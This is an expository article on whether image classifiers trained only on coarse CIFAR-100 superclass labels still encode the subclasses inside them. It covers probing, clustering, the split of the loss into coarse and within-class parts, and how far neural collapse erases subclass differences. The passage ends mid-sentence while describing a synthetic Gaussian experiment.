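# Whether networks trained on coarse labels still represent the subclasses inside them

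## What it means for a network to represent a subclass it was never taught

An image classifier is a neural network that takes in a picture and returns a label from a fixed list. The people who train it choose how coarse the labels are, so a photograph of a city bus might be labelled "vehicle" or "bus". If buses and bicycles are both labelled "vehicle" in training, the network may still compute different internal numbers for the two. That difference matters when somebody needs to divide the category later. For example, a shop that labelled its catalogue by broad product type may now want to search it by model. Similarly, the designers of a system that learned a single value for everything under a broad concept may now want it to treat some of those things differently.

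CIFAR-100, a collection of 60,000 small colour photographs, is a common test bed. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* lists its 100 subclasses, each with 500 training and 100 test images, and its 20 superclasses, each containing five subclasses. Every image has a fine label for its subclass and a coarse label for its superclass. The superclass "vehicles 1", for instance, contains bicycles, buses, motorcycles, pickup trucks and trains.

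Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023), in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, trained ResNet-18, a widely used image network, on the 20 coarse labels alone. They then plotted the vector the network computes for each picture just before its output layer, using a two-dimensional map that keeps neighbouring vectors close together. Within "vehicles 1", bicycles and motorcycles overlapped but were separate from buses, pickup trucks and trains. Among the non-insect invertebrates, crabs and lobsters overlapped, while snails, spiders and worms were more clearly separated.

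Touvron, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2020) measured this in *Grafit*. They trained the larger ResNet-50 on the same 20 labels, then gave each test picture the most common fine label among the training pictures with the most similar vectors. This label was correct 71.8% of the time. Someone who always knew the superclass and guessed at random among its five subclasses would be right 20% of the time. An earlier baseline with the same architecture and coarse labels had reached only 54.2%, and Touvron and colleagues credit the improvement to their stronger training recipe. Some of the gain may come from better recognition of the superclasses, but its size suggests that the coarse labels alone do not determine how much subclass information a network represents.

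A picture's features are the vector the network computes just before its output layer. The output layer, or head, is linear. It multiplies the features by a table of weights to get one score per label, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one. Training adjusts all the network's weights to reduce the cross-entropy loss, which for one picture is the negative logarithm of the probability on the correct label. This loss is near zero for a confident right answer and large for a confident wrong one.

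### Four meanings of "represent"

People who say that such a network "represents" buses may be making any of four claims:

1. The information is present. Some procedure, however elaborate, could recover the subclass from the features.
2. A linear probe can decode it. A linear probe is a linear classifier that researchers train on the frozen features, using examples with fine labels.
3. The subclasses form clusters, which an algorithm can find without any fine labels.
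4. The network's own output uses it, so that changing this part of the features changes the answer.

Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) make similar distinctions in *Use and usability*, a review of how neuroscientists, computer scientists and philosophers talk about representation. They distinguish between the information an internal state carries, its usefulness for a goal, its format and its actual causal role. They don't list clusters, which matter for dividing a category because the person dividing it may have no fine labels.

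A toy network shows how one of these claims can be true while another is false. It sorts pictures into vehicles and animals, and every vehicle is a bus or a bicycle. Its features are two numbers, u and v. Because u equals 1 for every vehicle, only v can distinguish a bus from a bicycle, but the head computes its scores from u alone.

Suppose an activation v takes whole values from 1 to 100, odd for buses and even for bicycles. The subclass information is present, because anyone who knows the rule can recover the subclass from v without error. But a linear probe on v can only split the line at one point and call one side buses, and the best split classifies 51 of the 100 values correctly, barely better than chance.

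If the buses are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the bicycles evenly between 1 and 2, a linear probe that cuts at 1 makes no mistakes. If there is also a third feature, w, which is 0 for daytime pictures and 10 for night-time ones, a clustering algorithm set to find two groups will find day and night and miss the subclasses, even though the probe can still decode them.

In the final case, w is removed, all buses lie near v = 0, and all bicycles lie near v = 10. Clustering now separates the two subclasses perfectly, but the output doesn't use that separation. The head still gives v no weight, so moving a bus from v = 0 to v = 10 doesn't change the probability of "vehicle".

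To say that a subclass distinction is present somewhere in a network's internal state is a very weak claim. Jacobsen, Smeulders and Oyallon (2018), in *i-RevNet*, built an image classifier in which every step before the final pooling and projection can be reversed to recover the original picture exactly. Its first guess was wrong on 24.7% of pictures in ImageNet, a benchmark with 1,000 classes. An ordinary ResNet had the same error rate, though with 26 million parameters rather than 181 million. Such a network retains everything in the picture until those final steps, whatever labels it trains on. Outside vision, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that transformer language models map different input texts to different internal vectors, and recovered the exact text from those vectors, so in this sense a language model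 holds every distinction in its input text.

A network can contain information about a subclass in a form that a decoder cannot read. Baker and colleagues give the example of the eye. The signals leaving the retina contain the identity of the object in view, but the brain has to process them further before a linear decoder could read it. Linear decoding is popular because it approximates what the next stage of a network could readily use, so a successful linear probe is good evidence that the subclass information is easy to use. A failed probe is harder to interpret, because the information may be absent or in a form the probe cannot read, or the probe may have had too few examples.

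Experiments can also measure the gap between what can be decoded from a network and what the network uses. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, studied a vision transformer, a network that processes a picture as a set of patches plus one summary token, after fine-tuning it to count shapes. They copied the internal activations of chosen patches from a picture with two shapes into the network's run on a picture with one. In the final layers, linear probes could read the total count from the patches containing shapes with over 90% accuracy, yet copying those patches' activations did not change the answer. In the middle layers, the probes did poorly, but copying the activations changed the answer from one to two. The four claims therefore do not form a sequence in which each implies the ones before it, because an output can depend on something that a linear probe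 reads badly. The experiment demonstrates the gap, but it used one trained network and 20 pairs of pictures, and the network had been trained to count, so it does not show how common the gap is for untaught subclasses.

Some writers use the word "represent" only for information that a system uses. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses criteria from Harding that require activations to carry information about a property and the system to use that information for its task. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) uses the word more broadly but still insists on distinguishing the information a system carries from the information it uses. It cites work on human vision, where researchers can decode an object's category from much of the visual system, but only some of those signals predict how people categorise.

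Requiring a network to use a distinction before we say it represents that distinction is too strict for subclasses. After coarse training, the head should be expected to ignore the difference between buses and bicycles. This is little obstacle, because somebody with a few fine labels can fit a new head to the same features. "Use" is also ambiguous for a coarse classifier. Suppose one feature responds to buses, another to bicycles, and the head adds them to get its vehicle score. Deleting the bus feature would damage the output, but replacing a bus's features with a bicycle's would leave it unchanged. Whether the network "uses the subclass" therefore depends on which intervention one means.

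### What the coarse loss leaves open

It would be convenient if the loss settled the matter. A short calculation shows why it cannot. Take a network with an output for each of the 100 subclasses, and let the probability of a superclass be the sum of the probabilities of its five subclasses. For a picture of a bus,

−log p(bus) = −log p(vehicles 1) + log [ p(vehicles 1) / p(bus) ]

The left side is the loss under fine labels, and the first term on the right is the loss under coarse labels. What remains is a within-class loss, which falls to zero only when all the probability on "vehicles 1" sits on "bus". Pirovano, Milanesio and colleagues (2026), in *The Advantage of Fine-Grained Training*, derive this split for two superclasses, and the same algebra covers any number:

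fine loss = coarse loss + within-class loss

Suppose a network shown a bus assigns a probability of 0.6 to bus, 0.2 to bicycle and 0.1 to the other three vehicles together. The superclass gets 0.9, so the coarse loss is 0.11 (with natural logarithms) and the within-class loss is 0.41. If the network instead mistakes the bus for a bicycle, with 0.1 on bus and 0.7 on bicycle, the within-class loss rises to 2.20 but the coarse loss is still 0.11. Training on coarse labels minimises only the coarse loss, which subclass errors like this one do not affect.

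A network can still learn subclass differences when they help it predict the coarse label. Wheels and paws are enough to separate vehicles from animals, and Pirovano and colleagues point out that a network can solve such a task perfectly without telling cats from dogs. But cats and trucks share few visible features, so if they formed one superclass, learning to recognize each separately could help. This fits a second observation by Yang and colleagues, who found that subclasses were much better separated when they shuffled the CIFAR-100 classes into 20 arbitrary groups than when they used the official, semantically sensible ones. The loss function was the same in both cases, but the groups related to the images differently.

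*A Fiber Criterion for Representation Identifiability in Supervised Learning* (Sevetlidis, 2026) treats a classifier as features followed by a head. It proves that a property of the features follows from the network's input-output behaviour only if every permitted combination of features and head with that behaviour has the property. For example, suppose we add a coordinate to the features and give it zero weight in the head. Whatever the coordinate contains, the outputs and the loss stay the same on every possible picture. If it records the subclass, the new network represents the subclass while the original may not, and no test of their outputs can tell them apart.

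Identical outputs do imply identical features under some restrictions, such as requiring that the head never map two different feature vectors to the same output. Ordinary coarse classifiers are not guaranteed to meet this requirement. In ResNet-18, the head reduces 512 features to 20 scores, and the probabilities depend only on the 19 independent differences between those scores. The features can therefore vary in at least 493 independent directions without changing the probabilities.

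Sevetlidis's twins are a theoretical construction, but trained networks can come close to them. In *Wider Networks Learn Better Features*, Gilboa and Gur-Ari (2019) trained networks on three CIFAR-100 superclasses, varying the number of units in the layer before the head. Accuracy on the coarse labels hardly depended on this width. They then froze the networks and fitted new linear heads for the 15 subclasses, and accuracy on these rose with width. Equal accuracy is a looser match than identical outputs, but nobody could have picked out the network with the richer features from the coarse test scores alone.

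### Sufficient features and minimal features

Information theory has terms for this difference. Achille and Soatto (2017), in *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations*, call features sufficient for a task if they carry as much information about the label as the input does. Features are minimal if they carry the least information about the input of all sufficient features. Training on coarse labels rewards sufficiency, so the features risk losing the subclass only to the extent that something also pushes them towards minimality.

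CIFAR-100 groups 100 equally sized classes into 20 coarse classes of five. The coarse label therefore carries log₂ 20, or about 4.3 bits, and the fine label log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits. If each image determines its label, minimal features for the coarse task hold only the coarse label's 4.3 bits and none of the other 2.3, which identify the subclass within its coarse class. Sufficient features may keep all of those 2.3 bits or none.

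The loss affects which features count as minimal. Sevetlidis (2026), in *Bayes-Sufficient Representations in Supervised Learning*, considers two inputs whose probabilities of belonging to a class are 0.55 and 0.95. If only the final yes-or-no decision counts, the features may be the same for both. Cross-entropy scores the probabilities, so features that are optimal for it must distinguish the two inputs. Therefore, if blurry bicycles are harder to recognise as vehicles than blurry buses are, even minimal features will carry some information about the subclass, because they must reflect the difference in certainty.

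Achille and Soatto argue that noise during training and the stacking of layers both bias networks towards minimal features, which would strip out the subclass. The invertible classifier of Jacobsen and colleagues shows that a network can be accurate without minimal features. But they designed it to lose no information, so it is weak evidence of what ordinary training does.

A synthetic experiment in Sevetlidis's *Bayes-Sufficient Representations* used inputs that mixed a two-valued variable, which determined the label, with a five-valued one, which did not affect it. After training, probes recovered the two-valued variable perfectly from both narrow and wide networks. For the five-valued variable, they scored 20.0% on the narrow network, which is chance, and 31.3% on the wide one. The same probe scored 34.7% on a wide network with random, untrained weights, so it seems more likely that training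 failed to remove the extra information in the wide network than that it created it. The contrast between narrow and wide networks also appears for species within biological families in the iNaturalist photographs.

No one could have predicted those figures from the coarse labels or the coarse accuracy. To find out whether a given network represents its subclasses, we have to measure its features and know how training changes them. The best-known regularity in how features change, neural collapse, predicts that the differences between subclasses shrink to nothing.

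## Neural collapse and its prediction that subclasses vanish

Neural collapse is a pattern that appears in a classifier's features when training continues after the network labels almost every training picture correctly. The features of pictures with the same label become nearly identical. If buses and bicycles are both labeled "vehicle", a complete collapse would make the features of the training pictures useless for telling them apart.

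Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) first described the pattern in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*. They trained three families of image networks (VGG, ResNet and DenseNet) on seven datasets, from the handwritten digits of MNIST to ImageNet. Counting every learning rate they tried, they trained 480 networks. Each trained for 350 passes through the data (300 for ImageNet) with weight decay, a penalty that keeps the weights small. The "terminal phase" is the period after the training error reaches zero, but they dated it from 99.9% training accuracy (99.6% on ImageNet) because some of the datasets contain mislabelled pictures.

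### Four properties

Suppose there are C classes of equal size. Write h for the features of a training picture, μ_c for the mean features of class c, and μ_G for the mean over all classes. Two matrices then describe how the features spread out:

Σ_W = the average over pictures of (h − μ_c)(h − μ_c)ᵀ

Σ_B = the average over classes of (μ_c − μ_G)(μ_c − μ_G)ᵀ

Σ_W records the variation within classes, and Σ_B records how far apart the class means are. Papyan and colleagues found four trends as training went on:

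- **NC1, variability collapse.** Σ_W → 0, so every picture's features approach the mean of its class.
- **NC2, symmetric class means.** The lengths ‖μ_c − μ_G‖ become equal, and the cosine of the angle between any two centred class means approaches −1/(C − 1). This is the widest angle that all pairs can share: 120 degrees for three classes, and about 93 degrees for the 20 coarse labels of CIFAR-100.
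- **NC3, self-duality.** Let W be the head's weights and M the matrix whose columns are the centred class means. Then Wᵀ/‖W‖ − M/‖M‖ → 0, so the head's weight vector for a class points in the same direction as that class's mean.
- **NC4, nearest class centre.** The label with the highest score, argmax_c (w_c·h + b_c), becomes the label with the nearest mean, argmin_c ‖h − μ_c‖.

To measure the first trend they used

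NC1 = (1/C) Tr(Σ_W Σ_B†)

where Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The symbol † marks the pseudoinverse, which inverts Σ_B along the directions in which the class means differ and is zero in all other directions. The formula therefore compares the variation within classes to the distances between them. It fell during training for the dataset and network combinations they plotted, and continued to fall well into the terminal phase.

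Papyan and colleagues also proved that the last two properties follow from the first two if the head is optimal for the features it receives. NC1 matters most for subclasses because only it rules out differences between the features of pictures with the same label.

### Why same-label features should merge

The usual explanation of collapse rests on a simplified problem, the unconstrained features model. It drops the network below the head and treats the features of each training picture as free variables, on the grounds that a large enough network could produce any features at all. Hong and Ling (2024), in *Beyond Unconstrained Features*, study an objective of this kind:

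(1/N) Σ ℓ(W h_i, y_i) + (λ_W/2) ‖W‖² + (λ_H/2) Σ ‖h_i‖²

Here ℓ is the cross-entropy loss for picture i with label y_i. The other two terms penalise large weights in the head and large features, and the sums run over all N training pictures.

A short argument shows that the minimum has no room for subclasses. Keep the head W fixed, and consider the n pictures labelled "vehicle", whose features have mean m. Cross-entropy is a convex function of the features, so the average loss over several points is at least the loss at their average (Jensen's inequality):

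(1/n) Σ ℓ(W h_i, vehicle) ≥ ℓ(W m, vehicle)

Giving every vehicle the features m therefore cannot increase the loss. The penalty on feature size is strictly convex, and it splits into two parts:

Σ ‖h_i‖² = n‖m‖² + Σ ‖h_i − m‖²

Replacing the features with their mean removes the second part, which is positive unless the features are already identical. This lowers the objective, so no arrangement in which two vehicles have different features can be a minimum.

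In the earlier toy network, the head's output depends on u but not v. If buses have features (1, 1) and bicycles (1, −1), their mean is (1, 0) when the two are equally common. Moving every vehicle to that mean leaves the loss unchanged and halves the squared length of its features, from 2 to 1. Only the λ_H term favors this move, so the two arrangements would be equally good if λ_H were zero.

The pictures enter the objective only through their labels, so the model predicts that subclasses merge completely whether a superclass contains bicycles and motorcycles or cats and trucks. It predicts the same for randomly assigned labels, and Yang and colleagues cite an earlier random-label experiment that supports this. But the model cannot account for their own finding that subclasses are better separated in shuffled superclasses than in the official ones.

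A real network computes features from pixels, using the same weights for every picture, whereas the unconstrained model can set each picture's features separately. In a real network, bringing buses and bicycles to the same point may require larger weights in the earlier layers, which weight decay penalizes. The unconstrained model has no penalty for merging them. The derivation therefore identifies a pressure towards erasing subclasses, but it doesn't measure how strongly the data counteract that pressure.

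### How far real networks collapse

On easy datasets, the training features come very close to the predicted points. Sakamoto and Sato (2025), in *Explaining Grokking and Information Bottleneck through Neural Collapse Emergence*, trained a four-layer network on MNIST, and by step 100,000 the features of each digit's training examples had gathered into what looked like a single point.

Harder datasets leave more variation. In *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022) trained networks on five datasets until the training loss was close to zero, but the remaining variation was not always near zero on CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) or STL-10 (a small set of object photographs).

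Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report in *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization* that collapse does not occur on ImageNet. Variation within classes remains substantial and differs between classes. Their ResNet-50 correctly classified every test picture of its best class but only 16% of those of its worst, and the classes with lower accuracy had more widely spread features. This is compatible with the falling curves of Papyan and colleagues, because a quantity can fall throughout training and still end far from zero. Papyan and colleagues also made ImageNet easier to fit by using only 600 pictures per class and no data augmentation (random alterations of the training pictures).

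In a preliminary experiment on 1,000 MNIST digits, Hui and colleagues found that the last hidden layer collapsed earliest and most, and the first layer collapsed least. If the same holds for coarse labels, an earlier layer may retain a subclass difference that has almost disappeared from the last one.

How much a network collapses also depends on when training stops. *Trojan Cleansing with Neural Collapse* (2024) describes collapse as gradual, with signs appearing even before the terminal phase. Most of it happens after the network has fit the labels, and Sakamoto and Sato explain this delay theoretically. For networks trained by gradient descent on a squared-error loss, with learning rate η and weight decay λ, their theorem guarantees a small training loss after a number of steps proportional to 1/η, and small within-class variation after a number proportional to 1/(ηλ). Halving the weight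 decay therefore doubles only the second number. In their MNIST experiments, collapse happened earlier with stronger weight decay.

A network can thus fit its coarse labels long before it has removed the differences within each label. Some networks never reach the terminal phase. Hui and colleagues point out that a model trained for less than one pass through its data does not fit its training set in this sense and will not show the collapse, and that developers often train this way on internet-scale data.

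Researchers disagree about whether weight decay is necessary. Hong and Ling call regularisation crucial and cite experiments in which networks without it fitted the data but did not collapse. Min, Zhu and Vidal (2025), in *Neural Collapse under Gradient Flow on Shallow ReLU Networks*, cite other work that observed collapse without explicit regularisation. They also prove that a weaker form can occur without it, in which the features of a class end up on a line through the origin rather than at one point. In their setting, gradient descent from very small initial weights favours solutions that separate the classes by a wide margin, and this preference replaces weight decay. Weight decay therefore seems to be a reliable way to get collapse, but not the only way.

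### New pictures

Everything so far concerns the pictures a network trained on. The unconstrained features model doesn't apply to new pictures, because its objective has variables only for the training pictures. But anyone who wants to divide a category later will mostly be working with new pictures.

Hui and colleagues distinguish two ways in which collapse could extend to new pictures. In strong test collapse, the features of every new picture converge to the point for its correct class. This definition is too strict, because it covers training sets of any size, so even a network trained on ten examples would have to classify as well as any classifier could. In weak test collapse, the features of every new picture converge to one of the class points, though possibly the wrong one.

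Even the weak form would erase subclasses. Suppose a network learns to sort the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two superclasses of five, and maps every new picture to one of two points. No classifier on those features could exceed 20% accuracy on the ten original classes. This would be class collapse, in which no linear classifier on the features of new examples can tell subclasses apart better than chance.

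Hui and colleagues found neither form. When they trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the variation among training pictures fell towards zero, while the variation among test pictures levelled off well above it. They saw the same gap across five datasets and three families of networks. Enlarging the CIFAR-10 training set from 12,500 to 50,000 pictures reduced the variation among test pictures but left more among training pictures when training stopped.

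Galanti, György and Hutter (2021), in *On the Role of Neural Collapse in Transfer Learning*, had come to the opposite conclusion, that collapse does extend to new pictures. For two classes, they divide the average variance of the features by the squared distance D² between the class means:

V = (Var₁ + Var₂) / (2D²)

They proved that, if the class means stay apart, V on new pictures exceeds V on training pictures by at most a few terms that typically shrink as the number of training pictures per class grows. In their experiments, V fell during training on both training and test pictures.

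The two groups disagree mainly about how much variation can remain for the result to count as collapse. Hui and colleagues require the variation to vanish as training continues indefinitely on a training set of fixed size, and say that the results of Galanti and colleagues do not meet that standard. They do not deny that Galanti and colleagues show a reduction. Both groups' results indicate that the features of new images move closer to their class means without reaching them.

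A contraction of this kind may leave subclasses perfectly readable. Suppose two superclasses have equal variance, and one consists of two equally common subclasses whose means are a distance δ apart. The variance of that superclass is at least δ²/4, so δ can be at most 2√V times D. With V = 0.01, buses and bicycles could still be a fifth as far apart as vehicles and animals are. If each subclass were tightly packed, a linear probe would separate them without error.

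Galanti and colleagues also trained networks on between 5 and 60 classes and measured V between pairs of classes absent from training. V was usually higher than for the training classes, but it fell as the number of training classes rose, and a linear classifier could learn the new classes from a few examples each. So supervised training can produce features that separate categories nobody labelled. This is somewhat encouraging for subclasses, but the new classes were not contained in any training class, so training did not push them together under a shared label.

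In an experiment closer to the subclass case, Hui and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 to tell four kinds of objects (airplanes, automobiles, ships and trucks) from four kinds of animals (birds, cats, frogs and horses), and saved the network at various stages. They then trained each saved version on the eight separate classes, using 10,000 other pictures. The more collapsed the starting network was, the lower its final accuracy. A smaller network that first learned to tell odd digits from even ones showed the same pattern on all ten digits.

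These results fit the prediction that collapse gradually removes subclass information. They are indirect evidence, though, because the second round of training changed the whole network rather than testing what its existing features represented. The more collapsed versions had presumably also trained for longer, so another effect of long training could have made them harder to retrain.

### Theories that include the data

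Since 2024, several groups have proved collapse for networks that compute their features from actual inputs. How relevant each proof is to subclasses depends on what it assumes about pictures that share a label. If it requires them to resemble one another, it has little bearing on a class that contains both buses and bicycles.

Hong and Ling analyse shallow networks. A network with one hidden layer can place all the vehicles at one point only if there is a direction in the input space along which every vehicle has the same positive value and every other picture has a value of zero or less. Such a direction always exists if the training pictures are linearly independent, whatever the classes contain, but this requires at least as many input dimensions as pictures. Image datasets often have many more pictures than dimensions. A CIFAR-10 picture consists of 3,072 numbers, and each class has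 5,000 training pictures, so an exact collapse in this kind of network would take a coincidence in the data.

For the cases in between, Hong and Ling assume that each class is a single Gaussian cloud, which excludes a class made of several separate groups. They also show that, in a network with two hidden layers, if the first is wide enough, the best solution is fully collapsed for any training set of unit-length inputs in which no two are parallel. This result covers classes made of several groups, but it doesn't establish whether training finds the collapsed solution. Like the unconstrained model, it also assumes a direct penalty on the size of the features, whereas ordinary weight decay penalises the weights.

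Wu and Mondelli (2025), in *Neural Collapse beyond the Unconstrained Features Model*, go further on both points. Their network has a very wide first layer, and its training includes weight decay and some random noise. They show that wherever the loss and its gradient are both small, the features of the training pictures take the form

features = (a term that depends only on the label) + (a remainder)

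and that the remainder shrinks with the loss and the gradient. They then prove that training reaches such places. Any trace of the subclass has to be in the remainder. The proof assumes that the inputs are bounded and that in at least one coordinate they are all different and non-zero, which allows a class to contain subclasses as unlike as one wishes.

They also ran two experiments on merged classes. The first grouped the MNIST digits by their remainder after division by 3, so that 0, 3, 6 and 9 shared a label. The second used three superclasses of CIFAR-100 (aquatic mammals, large carnivores and people), with features from a ResNet-50 already trained on ImageNet as inputs. In both, variation within the merged classes fell to a small share of the total. This is the most direct support here for the claim that training tends to erase differences within superclasses too, at least for training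 pictures and small networks.

The theorem of Min and colleagues applies to far fewer cases. It requires any two inputs with the same label to be positively correlated and any two with different labels to be negatively correlated. Very dissimilar subclasses would violate the first condition. Even where the theorem holds, the features could still carry subclass information. The features of a class lie along one line, but their lengths depend on the input, so buses could on average be further along it than bicycles.

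The result of Sakamoto and Sato on the timing of collapse requires bounded inputs and a particular kind of network and initialisation, but it does not require the pictures in a class to be alike. It therefore seems to cover mixed classes. They also connect collapse to the idea of minimal features. They rescale the features so that the longest has length 1, and add a little random noise with standard deviation σ to each coordinate, because without noise the amount of information can be infinite. The information that the features carry about the picture beyond its label is then at most

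(within-class variance) / (2σ²)

A subclass is this kind of information. If the variance is 0.0001 and σ is 0.01, the bound is 0.5 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). Identifying one of two equally common subclasses takes 0.69 nats, so one could not reliably identify the subclass from the features. But if σ is 0.001, the bound rises to 50 nats and rules nothing out. Whether a given amount of collapse erases a subclass therefore depends on how precisely one can read the features, and a computer can read them very precisely.

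All these theorems limit how much the network's representations of pictures with the same label can differ, but they don't show that the remaining differences are unrelated to the subclass.

### What the standard measure leaves out

Even the size of the differences is harder to judge than a reported NC1 value suggests. The C centred class means add up to zero, so they span at most C − 1 directions. The pseudoinverse Σ_B† is zero in every direction perpendicular to that span. If P is the projection onto the span, then

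Tr(Σ_W Σ_B†) = Tr(P Σ_W P Σ_B†)

and any variation outside the span drops out of the calculation, however large it is.

Suppose vehicles and animals are the only classes, and all animals have the features (−1, 0). Half the vehicles are buses at (1, 1), and half are bicycles at (1, −1). The class means are (1, 0) and (−1, 0). They differ only in the first coordinate, so the only non-zero entry of Σ_B† is a 1 in the top left corner. The features vary within classes only in the second coordinate, so the only non-zero entry of Σ_W is 0.5 in the bottom right corner. The product of the two matrices is zero, so NC1 is zero. Yet the buses and bicycles are 2 units apart, as far apart as the two class means.

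In a ResNet-18 trained on 20 coarse labels, NC1 therefore leaves out at least 493 of the 512 dimensions. If the network has also reached NC3, the head's weights lie within the span of the class means, so its output doesn't depend on those dimensions or any subclass differences in them. The unconstrained features model penalizes feature length in every direction, so the theory predicts that these differences will shrink too, but an NC1 value near zero cannot confirm that they have.

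Other measures do not have this gap. Sakamoto and Sato define NC1 as Tr(Σ_W)/Tr(Σ_B), which counts variation in all directions and equals 0.5 in the example. Hui and colleagues' formula is equivalent when the classes are of equal size. Wu and Mondelli divide the variation within classes by the total variation, which gives one third. The low values reported with these measures for merged digits and CIFAR-100 superclasses are therefore better evidence that subclasses have drawn together than low values of the original measure would be. Yang and colleagues used the original formula to confirm collapse in a network trained on merged CIFAR-10 classes, but the classes that had been merged were still clearly separable in its features.

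## Subclass structure inside collapsed classes

Yang and colleagues tested directly whether collapse erases subclasses by merging classes in CIFAR-10. The dataset has ten classes, numbered from 0 (airplane) to 9 (truck), and they gave the same label to any two classes whose numbers differ by five. This produced five coarse labels: airplane and dog, automobile and frog, bird and horse, cat and ship, and deer and truck. The numbering has no meaning, so these pairs are close to arbitrary. Pairs drawn at random gave similar results.

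They trained a ResNet-18 on the five labels for 350 epochs (passes through the data), long after it had labelled every training picture correctly. To confirm that the network had collapsed, they used the original NC1 formula and a measure of how symmetric the class means are. If M is the matrix whose columns are the C centred class means, I the identity matrix and 1 a column of ones, that measure is

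NC2 = ‖ MᵀM/‖MᵀM‖ − (I − 11ᵀ/C)/√(C − 1) ‖

With C = 5, this measure is zero when all five class means have the same length and every pair has a cosine of −1/4. Both measures behaved as neural collapse predicts, so by the usual standards the features had collapsed to five points.

### Distances between the original classes

They then went back to the ten original classes, which the network had never received as labels. For classes i and j, with n_i and n_j pictures, they computed the average squared distance between the features of a picture from one and a picture from the other:

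D_ij = (1/(n_i n_j)) Σ_u Σ_v ‖h_u^(i) − h_v^(j)‖²

This gives a ten-by-ten table. If the classes collapsed completely, twenty entries would be close to zero: the ten on the diagonal, which compare a class with itself, and the ten that compare a class with its merged partner. If the features instead reflected the content of the pictures and not the labels, only the diagonal entries would be small.

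Yang and colleagues drew the table at epochs 20, 120, 240 and 350. The diagonal entries shrank first and the entries for merged partners shrank later, but the diagonal entries were still clearly smaller at epoch 350. Two dogs were still closer together on average than a dog and an airplane, although the network had long since reached zero training error on a label that covered both.

They also mapped each superclass in two dimensions with t-SNE, a method designed to keep neighbouring points close together. Each map contained two well-separated groups, which matched the original classes. After a longer run of 1,000 epochs, airplanes and dogs still formed separate groups. These maps can't be used to measure the size of the separation, because t-SNE adjusts its scale to how crowded the points are, so a tiny gap in the features can look wide on the map.

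### Recovering ten classes from five labels

To measure how much of the original labelling the features retained, Yang and colleagues tried to reconstruct it without using any of the ten labels:

1. They took the features of the training pictures from the coarse-trained network and used t-SNE to reduce each picture's features to two numbers.
2. Within each superclass, they ran k-means on these pairs of numbers and asked for two clusters. This algorithm assigns every point to the nearer of two centres, moves each centre to the mean of its points, and repeats.
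3. They treated the resulting ten clusters as labels and trained a linear classifier to predict them from the full features.
4. They tried the possible ways of matching clusters to class names, and reported the highest accuracy on the original test set.

The classifier identified over 93% of the test pictures correctly, about as many as a linear classifier trained on the same features with the true ten labels, or a ResNet-18 trained on the ten labels from the start. Guessing between the two subclasses of the correct superclass would give 50% accuracy.

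The theory of collapse leaves open whether subclass differences extend beyond the training pictures. In this network they do, since the score comes from test pictures, and the network shows no class collapse.

The setup made the subclasses easier to recover. K-means was given the correct number of subclasses in each superclass, two, whereas someone dividing "vehicle" might not know how many kinds to look for. The subclasses were also equally common, which suits k-means.

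Choosing the best matching of names to clusters is a smaller advantage. If each cluster must take its name from its own superclass, there are 2⁵ = 32 matchings, and one correctly named picture from each superclass would usually be enough to choose among them. The choice could not have produced the high score either, because even the best matching would score about 50% if the clusters were unrelated to the original classes.

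Sohoni and colleagues found separate subclasses when the network was much more accurate on some subclasses than on others, and they attributed the separation to that difference. Yang and colleagues later found separation without that gap in accuracy.

### Small differences that are easy to read

NC1 can be close to zero while a linear classifier separates the subclasses almost perfectly. This can happen when the subclasses differ in directions that NC1 doesn't measure, but also when NC1 measures all the variation, as an example with a single feature shows.

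Suppose that vehicles have an average value of 5 and animals an average of −5, so the superclass means are 10 apart. Buses are centred on 5.05 and bicycles on 4.95, a gap of 0.1. Within each subclass the values follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.01. The animals divide into two subclasses in the same way. Then

variance within a superclass = 0.05² + 0.01² = 0.0026

variance between superclasses = 5² = 25

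NC1 = ½ × 0.0026/25 ≈ 0.00005

This is a realistic value for a collapsed network. *Neural Collapse for Unconstrained Feature Model under Cross-entropy Loss with Imbalanced Data* (2023) reports that log NC1 was near −10 after 1,000 epochs for almost every network and dataset it tested. If the logarithm is natural, NC1 was about 0.000045.

Yet the bus and bicycle means are ten standard deviations apart. A cut at 5.00 is five standard deviations from each mean, so it misclassifies about three vehicles in ten million.

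If the gap between the subclasses is reduced to 0.01 and the spread within each is increased to 0.05, NC1 is still about 0.00005, but the best cut identifies the correct subclass only 54% of the time. The table compares these two cases with a third, in which the original gap and spread are both divided by 1,000.

| Gap between subclass means | Spread within a subclass | NC1 | Gap ÷ spread | Accuracy of the best cut |
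|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.00005 | 10 | 99.99997% |
| 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.00005 | 0.2 | 54% |
| 0.0001 | 0.00001 | 0.00000000005 | 10 | 99.99997% |

How easily the subclasses can be separated depends on the ratio of the gap between them to the spread within each one. If training shrinks every difference within a superclass by the same factor, NC1 falls by the square of that factor but the subclasses remain just as separable. Training can erase them only if it shrinks the gap faster than the spread. The theorems about collapse bound the total variation within a label but not this ratio.

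Computers round numbers, which limits how far the shrinking can go. Near 5, 32-bit numbers are about 0.0000005 apart, so a gap of 0.0001 is still readable. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in machine learning, the spacing near 5 is about 0.03, and rounding would erase the same gap.

### Where the separation is weaker

Subclass structure is easier to find when the merged classes look nothing alike, as with airplanes and dogs. Yang and colleagues suspected that a network might collapse a superclass whose members resemble one another. Their CIFAR-100 maps partly support this. The subclasses that overlapped, such as bicycles and motorcycles, were ones that people also find similar, and shuffling the superclasses reduced the overlap.

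Overlap on a t-SNE map is weaker evidence that subclasses have been lost than a failed linear probe, because two dimensions may not preserve a difference that the full features contain. Touvron and colleagues used the same 20 labels with a larger network, and their results suggest that many natural subclasses can still be read from the features.

Real photographs don't let anyone adjust the similarity of two subclasses while holding everything else fixed, so Yang and colleagues also used artificial data. They generated eight Gaussian clusters of 500 points each, merged them in pairs under four labels, and trained a network with one hidden layer for 1,000 steps. They summarised the result with a ratio of average squared distances:

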